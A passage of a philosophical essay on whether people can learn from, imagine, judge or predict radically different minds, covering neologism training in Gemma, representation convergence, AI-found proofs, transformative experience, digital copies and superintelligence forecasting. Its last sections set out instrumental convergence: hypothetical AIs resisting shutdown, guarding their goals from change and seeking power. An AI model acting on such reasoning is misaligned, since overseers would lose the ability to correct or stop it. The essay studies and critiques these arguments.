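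They tried to give people access to one machine concept, what Gemma, a small language model from Google, considers a good answer. They had Gemma answer each question several times and score its own answers, then trained a new word on the contrast between the best and the worst. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 for answers that were "extremely not" good. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma declined and warned about hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often among its lowest-scoring answers, so people did learn something from the word about how Gemma judges its own work.

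### How a model learns and explains a new word

A language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added one embedding to a version of Gemma and kept the rest of the model fixed. Suppose the embedding is for a new word, "blick", intended to mean "consisting of one sentence". A stronger model writes three one-sentence answers to each of 700 varied questions, and every question ends with a request for a blick answer. Training then adjusts the numbers for "blick", without giving Gemma a definition, until Gemma tends to produce such answers instead of its usual ones.

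The researchers tested seven properties on 100 new questions and measured how much of the possible change the word produced:

(score with the word − usual score) / (score in the training answers − usual score)

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, compared with 1.2 for the training answers. The new word cut the average to about two sentences, closing 98 per cent of the gap.

Next they asked Gemma twelve questions about what the word meant, such as what kind of response it describes, and a second model condensed the answers into an instruction. To test this instruction, they replaced the new word in the request with it and measured the effect again. They did the same with single words that Gemma had offered as synonyms.

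| Property of the answers | Gap closed by the new word | By the explanation | By the best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The explanations work surprisingly well, considering that Gemma had only learned to behave in a certain way, not to describe that behaviour. But an instruction can pass this check without explaining the word well. Gemma's explanation of the word for wrong answers was to use a confused or unhelpful tone, misspellings and perhaps a random string of characters. Someone who followed it would give wrong answers but wouldn't know that the word meant "wrong".

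Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for its word for one-sentence answers. The researchers thought this odd, but asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini, a much larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it means "brief" to both models but not to people. The councillors faced the same danger with the word "unsafe", and checking that a word reliably produces the same response would not reveal such a difference in meaning.

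In most of these experiments, people already had the concept and were teaching it to the machine. One new word came closest to naming an unfamiliar concept. It stood for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer, a property that readers cannot see directly. Gemma gave such answers 67 per cent of the time when prompted with the new word, against 28 per cent when given only a few examples. So people can request this property without knowing what the answers have in common. With this method, Gemma could process the new words in its input but not produce them. A machine would need to produce a new word to tell people something with it, and *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) removes the restriction that prevented this.

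### Whether networks converge on the same representations

New words would matter less if improving networks came to represent the world in the same way. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that more capable networks converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they have different designs and one learns from pictures while another learns from text. The name refers to Plato's view that a single reality lies behind what we perceive.

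To test this, researchers compare how two networks arrange the same items. One common measure uses nearest neighbours. For example, a vision network might process 1,000 photographs while a language model processes their captions. For each item, the researcher lists the ten others that each network represents most similarly, then counts how many appear on both lists. Both lists for a sparrow might include the finch and the robin. Two unrelated networks would share about 1 per cent of neighbours by chance. Other measures compare the overall arrangement of the items. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) recounts experiments with several kinds of model in which such agreement increased with capability.

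Part of that increase came from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks get higher scores even when they do not represent things more similarly. One reason is that studies often compare many pairs of layers, and a chance match becomes more likely as the number of pairs grows. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 24 layers each have 576.

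Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items so that the pictures no longer matched their captions, recalculating the scores, and counting only agreement beyond the shuffled scores. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how close the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on which items are neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* cautions that the measures of overall arrangement and the measures of neighbours differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

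Even full convergence among networks would be weak evidence about other minds. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, so networks trained on such material may converge because of that shared human source. Hewitt and colleagues, who argue for new words, also doubt that the gap between human and machine concepts will keep shrinking. They argue that it narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but that a machine that can do what no human can must have knowledge that humans lack. AlphaZero is consistent with both convergence and divergence. It independently learned many human chess concepts, and it seems to have learned others that human play lacked.

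### What a model can put into words

Like a person, a machine that explains itself may be able to report only some of its internal processing. People can describe a plan for dinner but not how their muscles keep them upright. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar division inside Claude, Anthropic's language model.

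Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is named after the mathematical table that records how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. As Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, it measures how an internal activation affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. If strengthening a pattern of activation makes the word "spider" more likely across many texts, the lens labels that pattern "spider", even when the model is writing about something else.

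Gurnee and colleagues call the set of patterns they found in this way the J-space. The model can report what is in the J-space and, on request, call something up there and hold it. It also uses the J-space for intermediate reasoning steps that it does not write out, and many other processes can draw on the contents. A model asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has might hold "spider" there before answering "eight". Much of the model's other processing happens automatically outside the J-space. The study drew on a theory of the human brain that Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they place the J-space in a band of the model's middle layers. Their questions also prompted some of Anthropic's later experiments.

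If this is right, some of a model's hidden reasoning already takes place in terms that people can read. But the lens finds patterns by their effect on words, so it is unlikely to have found a concept that has no word. Outside researchers might still be able to describe processes outside the J-space that the model itself cannot report, just as physiologists can explain how the body keeps its balance although nobody learns this by introspection. The finding does imply a limit on what people can learn by asking a model why it acted.

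### Proofs found by machines

Mathematics offers a different test, because AI systems now produce new results. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published that August, presents ten more results on long-standing problems. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments using about $2,000 of computing at an earlier model's prices. People wrote them up with the model's help, and the model translated them into a formal language in which a computer can check every step.

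In October OpenAI published a further collection of manuscripts, which also state their results in existing mathematics. Computers have checked only some of the proofs, and readers depend on specialists for the rest. OpenAI had noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in research mathematics is hard to establish without specialists. Even when a computer has checked a proof, people must still confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

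Checking a proof is different from understanding it, as the proof about coloured numbers showed. Being able to use its ideas for something else is a better sign of understanding. OpenAI reports that the AI-generated disproof of Erdős's conjecture has already inspired further work in mathematics and computer science. This is the company's own assessment, but if it is correct, some people understood the argument well enough to build on it within a few months.

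However, these proofs were likely to be expressible in existing concepts, because the model had learned from human mathematics, was working on questions humans had asked, and had to produce arguments that people could turn into papers. If a machine had a mathematical idea that fitted no existing definition, this procedure might never reveal it.

### Minds that share less with us

All these systems have a lot in common with people. AlphaZero learned without studying human games, but humans invented chess and its goal of checkmate. A grandmaster who follows one of its plans to the end can see that the position is winning, even if the first move was baffling. Language models learned from human writing and answer in human language. A posthuman mind might share neither our tasks nor our language, and people might then be unable to tell whether they had learned anything from it.

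For this reason, success in these tests is weaker evidence about such minds than failure would have been. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that humans can learn from any mind and that they can learn only from minds that share their tasks. She might give the grandmasters a 90 per cent chance of improving on the first view, and still an 80 per cent chance on the second, because chess is a shared task. Their improvement should then raise her confidence in the first view from 50 per cent to only about 53 per cent. If they had learned nothing, her confidence should have fallen to about 33 per cent.

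A harder test would use a machine that learned from something people did not write or design. For example, a network trained only on raw seismometer readings might predict earthquakes from patterns that no seismologist recognizes. If seismologists studied its predictions and then began to make some of their own without it, they would have learned from a system that had much less in common with them than AlphaZero has with a chess champion.

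## Whether we can imagine or judge the life of a radically different mind

A grandmaster who learns one of AlphaZero's ideas learns something about chess, but nothing about what it is like to be AlphaZero, if it is like anything. Similarly, someone could learn everything a posthuman knows about physics and still have no idea how its days feel. She might be able to judge whether those days were good, though people often assume she couldn't. Imagining a life and evaluating it are separate abilities, and a person can have either without the other.

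### A bat, a dog and an afternoon of tax returns

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (1974) says that an organism has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that organism. He chose bats because they are mammals, so hardly anyone doubts that they have experiences, yet most of them perceive the world mainly by sonar. These bats shriek and use the echoes to perceive the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of things nearby. A person can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in her mouth and hanging upside down in an attic, but that tells her only what it would be like for her to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. She can draw only on human experience, even when she imagines adding to it or subtracting from it.

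Nagel thought that a bat's experience has a definite character even if we cannot imagine it. Martians might be just as unable to imagine our experience, but we know they would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing precise it is like to be human. He inferred that some facts cannot be expressed in human concepts, a conclusion that Davidson's argument about translation would rule out. He also allowed that we might partly imagine a bat's experience. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and someone who knew what that was like might get a rough idea of what it is like to have a bat's sonar.

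We can also describe a bat's experience in general terms, since we believe that bats feel some version of pain, fear and hunger. General terms are often enough to judge a life. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015) describes a dog on a beach that dives after a tennis ball, chases a seagull without success and wags its tail throughout. We can see that the dog is having a good day without knowing what the beach is like for it.

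In the reverse case, people can imagine a life but not judge it. Suppose a digital mind copies itself 1,000 times at noon, the copies spend the afternoon filling in tax returns, and in the evening they merge into one. Anyone who has filled in a tax return can imagine the afternoon, but there is no accepted standard for deciding whether the merger kills a thousand people or nobody.

We may still be unable both to imagine a mind's life and to judge how well it is going. We can interpret a dog's behaviour because dogs are related to us and show pleasure and pain in similar ways. Nagel thought it likely that some conscious life elsewhere in the universe would not fit even our most general words for experience. If we could not tell whether a posthuman felt anything like pain or pleasure, our failure to imagine its life would also stop us judging it.

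### Why an expected-value calculation fails

Someone deciding whether to become posthuman would have to judge such a life for herself before living it. Choosing whether to have a child is a more common decision of this kind. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) argues that nobody can rationally make that choice based on what she thinks having a child would be like.

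Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something that, in practice, she could not have learned without it. Her model is Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows all the science of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room, and she learns what red looks like only when she leaves. An experience is personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be the person who has it, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Having a first child is usually both. Gaining a sense may be too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* points out that many people can choose this through surgery, for themselves or others.

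Becoming posthuman would presumably also be transformative in both ways. The usual way to make a risky decision is to calculate the expected value of each option,

EV(A) = Σ p(o) · v(o)

where p(o) is the probability of outcome o if she chooses A, and v(o) is its value to her. Applied to this choice, Paul's argument runs as follows.

1. The value of a posthuman life to her depends largely on what it would be like to live it.
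2. She cannot know what it would be like until she lives it.
3. So she has no grounds for any value of v(o), even a rough one, and cannot complete the sum.
4. Rules for decisions without probabilities do not help. The cautious "maximin" rule, for example, tells her to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but she does not know how bad the worst posthuman outcome would be.

She could guess a value and turn out to be right, but Paul would not count that as a rational choice.

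The change in her preferences would still be a problem even if she could fill in every value. Suppose she now rates her human life at 60 and the posthuman life at 20, but knows that after the change she would rate them at 30 and 95. Going by her present ratings, she should stay human, but if she changed, she would then think she had been right to do so. Standard decision theory uses the present ratings but gives her no reason to ignore the later ones.

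### Choosing in order to find out

In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, Paul proposed that people can still choose rationally if they instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like. A woman might have a child to find out who she would become as a mother, whether or not it makes her happy. Paul calls this choosing for the sake of revelation.

The proposal works well for tasting an unfamiliar fruit but is less convincing when the new life might be terrible. Torture would also reveal something new, but people refuse it because they know it is bad, and the proposal was supposed to work without that kind of knowledge. Someone who wants to discover what posthuman life is like must have some idea that it isn't like torture. She must also expect to be the one who makes the discovery. A mother can compare her life with the one she had before, but a posthuman might have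 so little in common with the woman who chose to become one that the woman's curiosity would never be satisfied.

The proposal also covers only people who change themselves. A company's engineers would not learn what it is like to be a posthuman mind by building one, so they could not justify the decision by their wish to find out.

Dougherty and colleagues argue that people can estimate the value of a transformative experience, and so calculate whether to choose it, even though nobody can know in advance exactly what it is like. They imagine a funfair with a "Mystery Closet" that gives visitors an extremely rare experience. Thousands of people have tried it and all say they greatly valued it, so a new visitor has excellent evidence that they would too. The calculation also works when reactions differ. Suppose half the people who eat durian, a strong-smelling fruit, quite like it and half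 find it slightly nauseating. Someone who values the pleasure at 4 and the nausea at −6 gets 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−6) = −1, and should not eat it. People can also use similar experiences as evidence. Someone who has hated every intensely salty food they have tried will probably hate Vegemite.

Paul objects that a woman who relies on such evidence has to ignore her own feelings. Her example is Anne, who has always expected motherhood to make her miserable but has a child because the figures suggest that it will make her happier. Paul finds this bizarre. Dougherty and colleagues answer that Anne has simply used other people's experience to learn what would satisfy her own preferences. This seems right, since patients do the same when they ask people who have had an operation how it went.

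But testimony may tell us much less about becoming posthuman. The first person to become posthuman would have no predecessors to consult. Later candidates could ask those who had already changed, but Paul gives an example of how this might go wrong. In her talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagined a one-time chance to become a vampire, with immortality, speed and strength. All your friends and relatives have become vampires, and they say it is the best thing ever. In her book, one of the vampires is a neighbour who used to be a vegetarian and was turned against her will, and she now loves it too. Paul (2019) asks how good this evidence is for an irreversible decision.

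Vampires' praise for their lives may be almost no evidence that those lives are better than human ones. Their lives may be better, or the bite may make people approve of being vampires however they live. If 95 per cent of vampires would praise their lives in either case, even a thousand favourable reports give no reason to prefer one explanation to the other. Reports from the Mystery Closet don't have this problem, because its visitors' tastes don't change inside. To learn more about vampires, we would need some who had changed back or had changed only in part. If those who had returned to human life still recommended becoming a vampire, that would be much stronger evidence.

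Dougherty and colleagues accept that such decisions are hard when preferences change, evidence is poor, or nobody can weigh the goods involved against each other, but they point out that these difficulties also arise for experiences people already know. A woman who has lived both with and without children might still be unable to rank the freedom to pursue her own projects against the joy of watching a child develop. Paul's argument therefore does not show that people cannot evaluate a life they cannot imagine. The more serious obstacle in the posthuman case is that the change may alter the person doing the judging.

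### Bostrom and Agar on what we would lose

Bostrom thinks some posthuman lives would be very good by standards we already have. In *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, he calls a being posthuman if its capacity for health and lifespan, thinking, or emotion is far beyond anything a present human could reach without new technology. He argues that people already value these capacities, and that someone who recovers from an illness or learns to understand music usually thinks her life has improved. It would be strange, on his view, if further gains stopped being valuable exactly at the present human maximum. His essay "Letter from Utopia" makes a similar argument in the voice of a posthuman.

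Bostrom borrowed an idea from the philosopher David Lewis to explain how people could have reason to want something they cannot imagine. Roughly, something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you were fully acquainted with it and thinking clearly. On this view, a child who finds opera boring might already have reason to value it, and a posthuman life can be good by our standards even though nobody has yet experienced it.

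The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues against radical enhancement in *Humanity's End* (2010). In his view, some experiences and ways of living are valuable to members of one species but may not be to members of another. A radically enhanced person would probably stop caring about much of what had given her life meaning. Suppose a woman loves playing simple piano duets with her sister. After enhancement she can compose symphonies in her head, and the duets are too simple to interest her. Bostrom would say that she has gained something better. Agar could reply that she valued the duets for more than musical pleasure, so more musical pleasure does not replace them.

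Bostrom's title suggests an answer, since children also lose interest in things they love as they grow up, and few people think they should stay children. He and the philosopher Toby Ord have also proposed a test for bias in favour of the way things are. Anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase a capacity, but not good to reduce it, needs to explain why its present level happens to be best. To apply this to the sisters, we can ask whether a woman born with the enhanced mind should give it up to enjoy simple duets. Most people would say no. Agar can agree, because this woman was never attached to such duets. Similarly, parents would not exchange their child for a more talented one, but their attachment gives other people no reason to want that particular child.

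Their disagreement therefore depends mainly on whether we have reason to preserve the things we value or only to produce as much value as possible. We can take a side without imagining a posthuman's experience. Agar's argument gives humans a reason not to change themselves, but it doesn't extend to an artificial mind built from scratch, which never had human attachments to discard.

Bostrom's argument is also limited, because he claims only that some possible posthuman lives would be very good, and he defines posthumans as beings with more of what we already value. Roden (2013) objects in *The Disconnection Thesis* that our descendants might instead lack some human capacities and have others for which we have no concept. For example, he suggests that they might share a rich form of thought that doesn't use language and lose the ability to have beliefs that a sentence could express. We could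 hardly describe this change as having more or less of a human capacity.

### Posthumans as beings that have split off

Roden wanted a definition of "posthuman" that did not assume improvement or depend on a list of essential human traits. He begins with the "Wide Human", the network of people and everything that depends on them and helps keep the network going, such as languages, cities, pets and toothbrushes. According to his disconnection thesis, a descendant of this network is posthuman if technical change has enabled it to leave the network and continue on its own, or if it descends from something that did. Descent includes manufacture as well as birth. AI systems in 2013 did not qualify because people had to build, maintain and power them. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) adds that only agents can disconnect, since otherwise every discarded phone would count as posthuman.

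The thesis doesn't describe what posthumans would be like, and Roden thinks we cannot find out beforehand. Very different technologies might lead to a disconnection, and the only sure proof that a technology is feasible is a working prototype. He therefore expects disconnection to be emergent, meaning that nobody can infer it from the starting conditions without letting the process run. He concludes that people could evaluate posthumans only by witnessing them or becoming them. If we have a duty to evaluate what our technology may produce, we therefore have an interest in producing it. In an earlier abstract in *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden goes further and prefers becoming posthuman to witnessing it, because those who change might shape the result.

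Roden's conclusion is too strong, because a definition can leave something open without making it unknowable. The definition of "emigrant" as someone who leaves a country doesn't specify where emigrants go, but we can find out. Roden himself accepts that the laws of nature limit any possible mind. His definition also requires posthumans to keep themselves going, which implies that they need energy and some means of repair.

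Even if nobody can predict which posthumans will appear, people can judge descriptions of them now. A world containing only minds in agony would be bad, however likely or unlikely it is. Roden gives a reason to think that posthumans are unpredictable, but this doesn't show that we can't evaluate them. Observing posthumans also wouldn't give us a standard for judging them if we didn't already have one.

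Becoming posthuman to judge posthuman life would have the same defect as asking the vampires, because the change might alter the person judging. Roden partly recognized this in 2018, when he wrote that we cannot deliberate about becoming posthuman without pre-empting the deliberation. By then he also thought there might be no criteria for recognizing a disconnection as it happened. That undermines his earlier result, because people cannot evaluate posthumans by witnessing them if they cannot tell that posthumans have appeared.

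Roden bases this doubt partly on an imaginary "hyperplastic" agent, which can alter any part of itself as finely as it likes. He assumes that mental states depend on physical ones but that nobody can infer one from the other. He concludes that such an agent could not work out what it would believe or want after altering itself, so it would have no use for ideas like belief and desire, and we could not use them to interpret it. But the agent could learn the effects of a change by making it in a copy of itself, seeing what the copy then wanted, and keeping a record, just as people learned that willow bark relieved pain long before they knew any chemistry. Roden also admits that significant hyperplasticity may not be possible in a world like ours.

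Another problem with Roden's practical advice is that an irreversible disconnection would provide the information only after people had made the decision it was supposed to inform. He replies that the strictest kind of caution would forbid nearly every technology, and that a more reasonable kind requires evidence that becomes available only when a disconnection is close. He also thinks that disconnections may happen by degrees, and that some beings might be able to think in both human and posthuman ways. If so, people could study partial and reversible cases first, and stop there if they disliked what they found.

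### A thousand copies for an afternoon

The copied mind with the tax returns tests ordinary words better than Roden's posthumans do, because we can specify exactly what happens to it. At noon the mind, Ada, pauses herself and starts 1,000 copies. Each works for six hours, so together they do 6,000 hours of work, about three years of full-time employment. At six o'clock a procedure merges them into one mind that remembers all 1,000 afternoons. Vinge considered such copying and merging an essential feature of the posthuman era, and wrote that it contradicts "our most deeply held notions of being".

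If a person is someone who can suffer and whom others must not harm, there are 1,000 people at three o'clock, because hurting one copy does not hurt the rest. But people also use "person" to identify somebody over time, as when a bank checks whether the person repaying a loan is the one who took it out. This second use fails for the copies. If they were all the same person as Ada, they would all be the same person as one another, yet one has a headache and the others don't.

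The philosopher Derek Parfit examined a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which surgeons divide his brain and put each half into a different body. Both of the people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. He would have survived if only one transplant had succeeded, so it seems absurd that he would not survive because both did. But they are two people, so they cannot both be him, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is the continuation of a person's memories, character and intentions, which can pass to more than one successor, rather than identity.

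Parfit's conclusion suggests a way to repair the concept of a "person". We could call each running mind an instance, and call all the instances that continue from Ada her lineage. The bank would then have a claim on the lineage, and the duty not to cause pain would apply to each instance. These terms don't answer the question of which copy is really Ada. Parfit thought we wouldn't need an answer, because we would already know everything that had happened. Someone who believes Ada has a soul will disagree, and new terms cannot settle that dispute.

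"Death" has a similar problem. When a human dies, her experience stops for good, and her memories and plans usually end with it. In the six o'clock merger, 1,000 separate streams of experience stop, but the memories survive. If the merger preserves everything, it is more like falling asleep than dying. Vinge similarly wrote that much of what we value, including knowledge, memory and thought, need never be lost.

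However, a merger may not preserve everything. Parfit suggested that when two people fuse, opposite desires of equal strength might cancel out, and a stronger one might survive in a weaker form. Suppose that by the end of the afternoon, 600 copies have decided to leave Ada's husband and 400 have decided to stay. The merged Ada might feel only a slight wish to leave, and the firm resolution of the 400 would be gone. A copy deleted before the merger loses an afternoon, much like a patient whose sedative prevents her from remembering an operation. If the copies had lived apart for twenty years, deleting one would destroy friendships and projects that no other copy shared, and "death" would seem the right word again.

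We can make the concept of death more precise by saying how much of a mind ends and what survives. Courts would still have to choose a threshold for murder. Doctors made a similar choice after ventilators began to keep hearts beating in patients whose brains had stopped working. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed counting such patients as dead.

Consent is harder to apply. Ada agreed to the merger at noon, and every copy remembers agreeing, but at five o'clock one of them refuses. A patient can normally withdraw her consent until the anaesthetic takes effect, which suggests that the copy can refuse too. But Ada would never have started 1,000 copies if any of them could stay and claim a share of her house. The concept of consent fails here because we assume that the person who agrees to something is the person it will happen to. The obvious fix is to ask each copy again before the merger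 and to require Ada to set aside enough money for any that refuse.

That repair would not be enough if somebody could edit the copies. Carl Shulman and Bostrom, who write about the ethics of digital minds, warn that informed consent may not protect a mind engineered to give it. Before starting the copies, an unscrupulous Ada could remove their wish to continue, and they would all cheerfully agree to merge. So we would also have to ask where their willingness came from. But upbringing shapes everyone's wishes, and nobody has a clear test for when such influence makes consent worthless, so this problem with the concept remains unsolved.

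Suppose the town holds an election and has 800 human voters. With one vote each, Ada's copies could elect anyone they liked. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2021) discusses the trouble that such rapid reproduction would cause for political equality. "One person, one vote" has worked because it takes years to raise a new voter. The town could instead give each lineage one vote, so that each copy has a thousandth of it. This is fair if the copies merge at six, but if they never merge and grow apart for decades, each has almost no say in the laws that govern her.

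The town could give a copy a full vote after eighteen years of separate life, as many countries do with children. A lineage could still take over by making enough copies and waiting, unless the town limited copying. But most people think that limiting how many children someone may have seriously violates her freedom. To prevent a takeover, the town would have to give up either equal votes or unlimited reproduction. We can state that choice clearly in ordinary language, although it is not obvious how to make it.

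### Whether the words for consciousness fit existing AI

Ada is an easy case in one respect, because the example assumes that each copy has experiences much like ours. We can't assume that about the AI systems that people already copy and interrupt. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan asks whether any idea of consciousness could fit these systems, without claiming that they are conscious.

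A language model produces text in small steps. An operator can pause the computation between steps for a second or a year without changing the next word. One model can run thousands of conversations at once, and a user can return to an earlier point in a conversation and continue it differently. None of this is possible with a living brain, whose activity is continuous.

People often describe consciousness as a stream that belongs to one self. If a language model had experiences, they might instead come in separate moments with gaps of any length between them. The self might be the model, a single conversation or the character the model plays in it, and each choice has odd consequences. If the self is the conversation, for instance, a user creates a second self by going back and asking a different question. Shanahan concludes that such cases stretch the language of consciousness to breaking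 point. He ends up close to the Buddhist idea of emptiness, that no fixed self underlies experience, and he thinks this should make us less confident that humans have one.

Some of these words are easier to adapt than he suggests. A patient under general anaesthetic also has a gap in her experience, and we say her stream of consciousness stopped and restarted. "Instance" and "lineage" would let us count branching conversations. But these changes concern only how many subjects there are and how long they last, and don't help with Nagel's question of whether there is anything it is like to be the system.

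The methods that Dougherty and colleagues recommend are little help here either. A dog's wagging tail is good evidence that it is enjoying itself, because the dog didn't learn to wag from descriptions of happy dogs. Language models have learned from many human descriptions of joy and pain, and could produce similar ones whether or not they felt anything. Such descriptions are therefore weak evidence of feeling, and since most of the models' behaviour consists of producing text, there is little else to observe.

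## What can be predicted about minds we do not understand

A chess fan can predict that a program will beat her without knowing whether it feels anything or what ideas lie behind its moves. Forecasters may be able to predict superhuman minds in a similar way. They could start from a mind's goal, the means that most goals require, the limits that physics and mathematics place on every mind, or the values of a mind's builders and its competition with other minds. Some of these starting points require much larger assumptions than others.

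### Outcomes without moves

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Its programmers could not have predicted all its moves without a computer's help. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a page on a reference site that covers AI safety, gives the same reason as Yampolskiy: if they could have, they could also have played as well as Deep Blue themselves. But the programmers knew that Deep Blue searched for winning moves, so they could be more confident of the result than of any single move. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses that term for being unsure what a smarter agent will do but confident of the result.

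Chess ratings turn that confidence into a number. The Elo formula gives a player's expected score in one game as

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is her rating lead over her opponent, a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99. A spectator who has never learned how the knight moves can use this formula, because ratings summarize past results and contain nothing about how anyone plays.

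A chess player can be confident that she will lose to Deep Blue even though she cannot predict its individual moves. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities that a human opponent would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves in the same position. Suppose that in each of forty positions she can narrow Deep Blue's choice to two moves that look equally good to her, although one of them is a blunder. Deep Blue finds the right move every time, while RandomBlue picks either move with equal probability and avoids all forty blunders in about one game in a trillion. She is equally unsure of each move in both games, but she should expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. A surprising move should worry her only if Deep Blue makes it, because it is then probably a good move for a reason she missed.

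In Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence*, a visitor to a strange city can predict that her friend will get her to the airport, even though she cannot predict any of the turns he will take. She needs to know only that he wants her to catch her flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough. One reader objected that a pinball also follows an unpredictable path to a predictable hole, though gravity is not intelligent. Another replied that the odds of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will end up, whereas predicting who will win a chess game requires knowing that the player is trying to win. A third reader compared the driver to a thermostat, which will keep a room at 20 degrees next month by switching the heating on and off, although nobody can predict when it will do so.

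In each of these cases, the forecaster knows the goal. If the visitor did not know where her friend was going, his skill would make his destination harder to predict, since a good driver can reach more places than a bad one. Similarly, someone who knows only that a superintelligence is very capable can expect it to change the world a great deal but cannot predict in which direction.

An observer could try to infer a system's goal from what it has achieved so far, as a guest can work out a thermostat's setting from a week of steady temperatures. But different goals can produce the same results until circumstances change. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a simple agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent also learned to value the keys themselves. In a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests, although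 an observer who had seen only its training would have predicted that it would open them.

Knowing a mind's goal lets us predict only part of the outcome. The prediction that Kasparov will win a chess game is consistent with a vast number of final positions. Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives every living person tumours to run its trials. A forecaster who knew the goal could have predicted the cure without predicting the tumours.

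Yudkowsky had earlier taken a very different view. In the 1998 symposium on Vinge's claim, he asked what life would be like after the singularity and answered "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. He argued that people imagine the future using default assumptions that come ultimately from evolution, large-scale physics and the strategic dealings of mortal beings, none of which would survive. This is a fair answer to a question about daily life, which we might not be able to answer even if we knew a being's goal. But Yudkowsky also made predictions. He expected human society to disappear and thought that the Earth and the Sun might become computing elements. He also thought that superintelligent beings would be better than us at working out what is good, and more likely to act on it. All but the first of these predictions concern what such beings would want or find useful.

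### Means that most goals require

In 2012 Bostrom gave three grounds for predicting what a superintelligence will try to do. If its designers succeed in giving it a particular goal, they can predict that it will pursue that goal. If they copy it from a human brain, it may inherit human motives. If nobody knows its goal, it may still have "convergent instrumental reasons" to act in certain ways, because many different goals call for the same means. The third ground matters most for a mind we do not understand, because Bostrom also holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) illustrates this thesis with a highly intelligent machine that computes the decimals of π and never concludes that it should do something more worthwhile.

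The thesis of instrumental convergence is that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means. Bostrom's list of these means contains survival, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a similar case in 2008 with the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He argued that it will resist being switched off, because it can't play afterwards. It will also seek more computing power to improve its play, and it will protect its goal from alteration, since a robot with a different goal would play less chess. The same reasoning applies to a machine that makes paperclips or proves theorems. Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turns the whole Earth into computers to improve its chance of proving a mathematical conjecture. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022)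 repeats Minsky's example, then proves that, under fairly broad conditions, most goals are best served by gaining power and resources.

Bostrom argues that because these things would help most agents, most agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow rejects that inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take up his time and probably fail. Thorstad adds that an agent usually wants several things at once. Money would help him too, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that anyone who predicts that AI will disempower humanity must show that such systems would pursue power almost no matter how much it harmed others.

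Gallow then tests the thesis directly by imagining a superintelligence called Sia whose desires nobody knows. He gives every possible world a random number for how well it satisfies her, so that no world is favoured in advance and one world's number gives no information about another's. Given a single choice between any two actions, such as dancing and building a data centre, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either.

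With more options or a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases.

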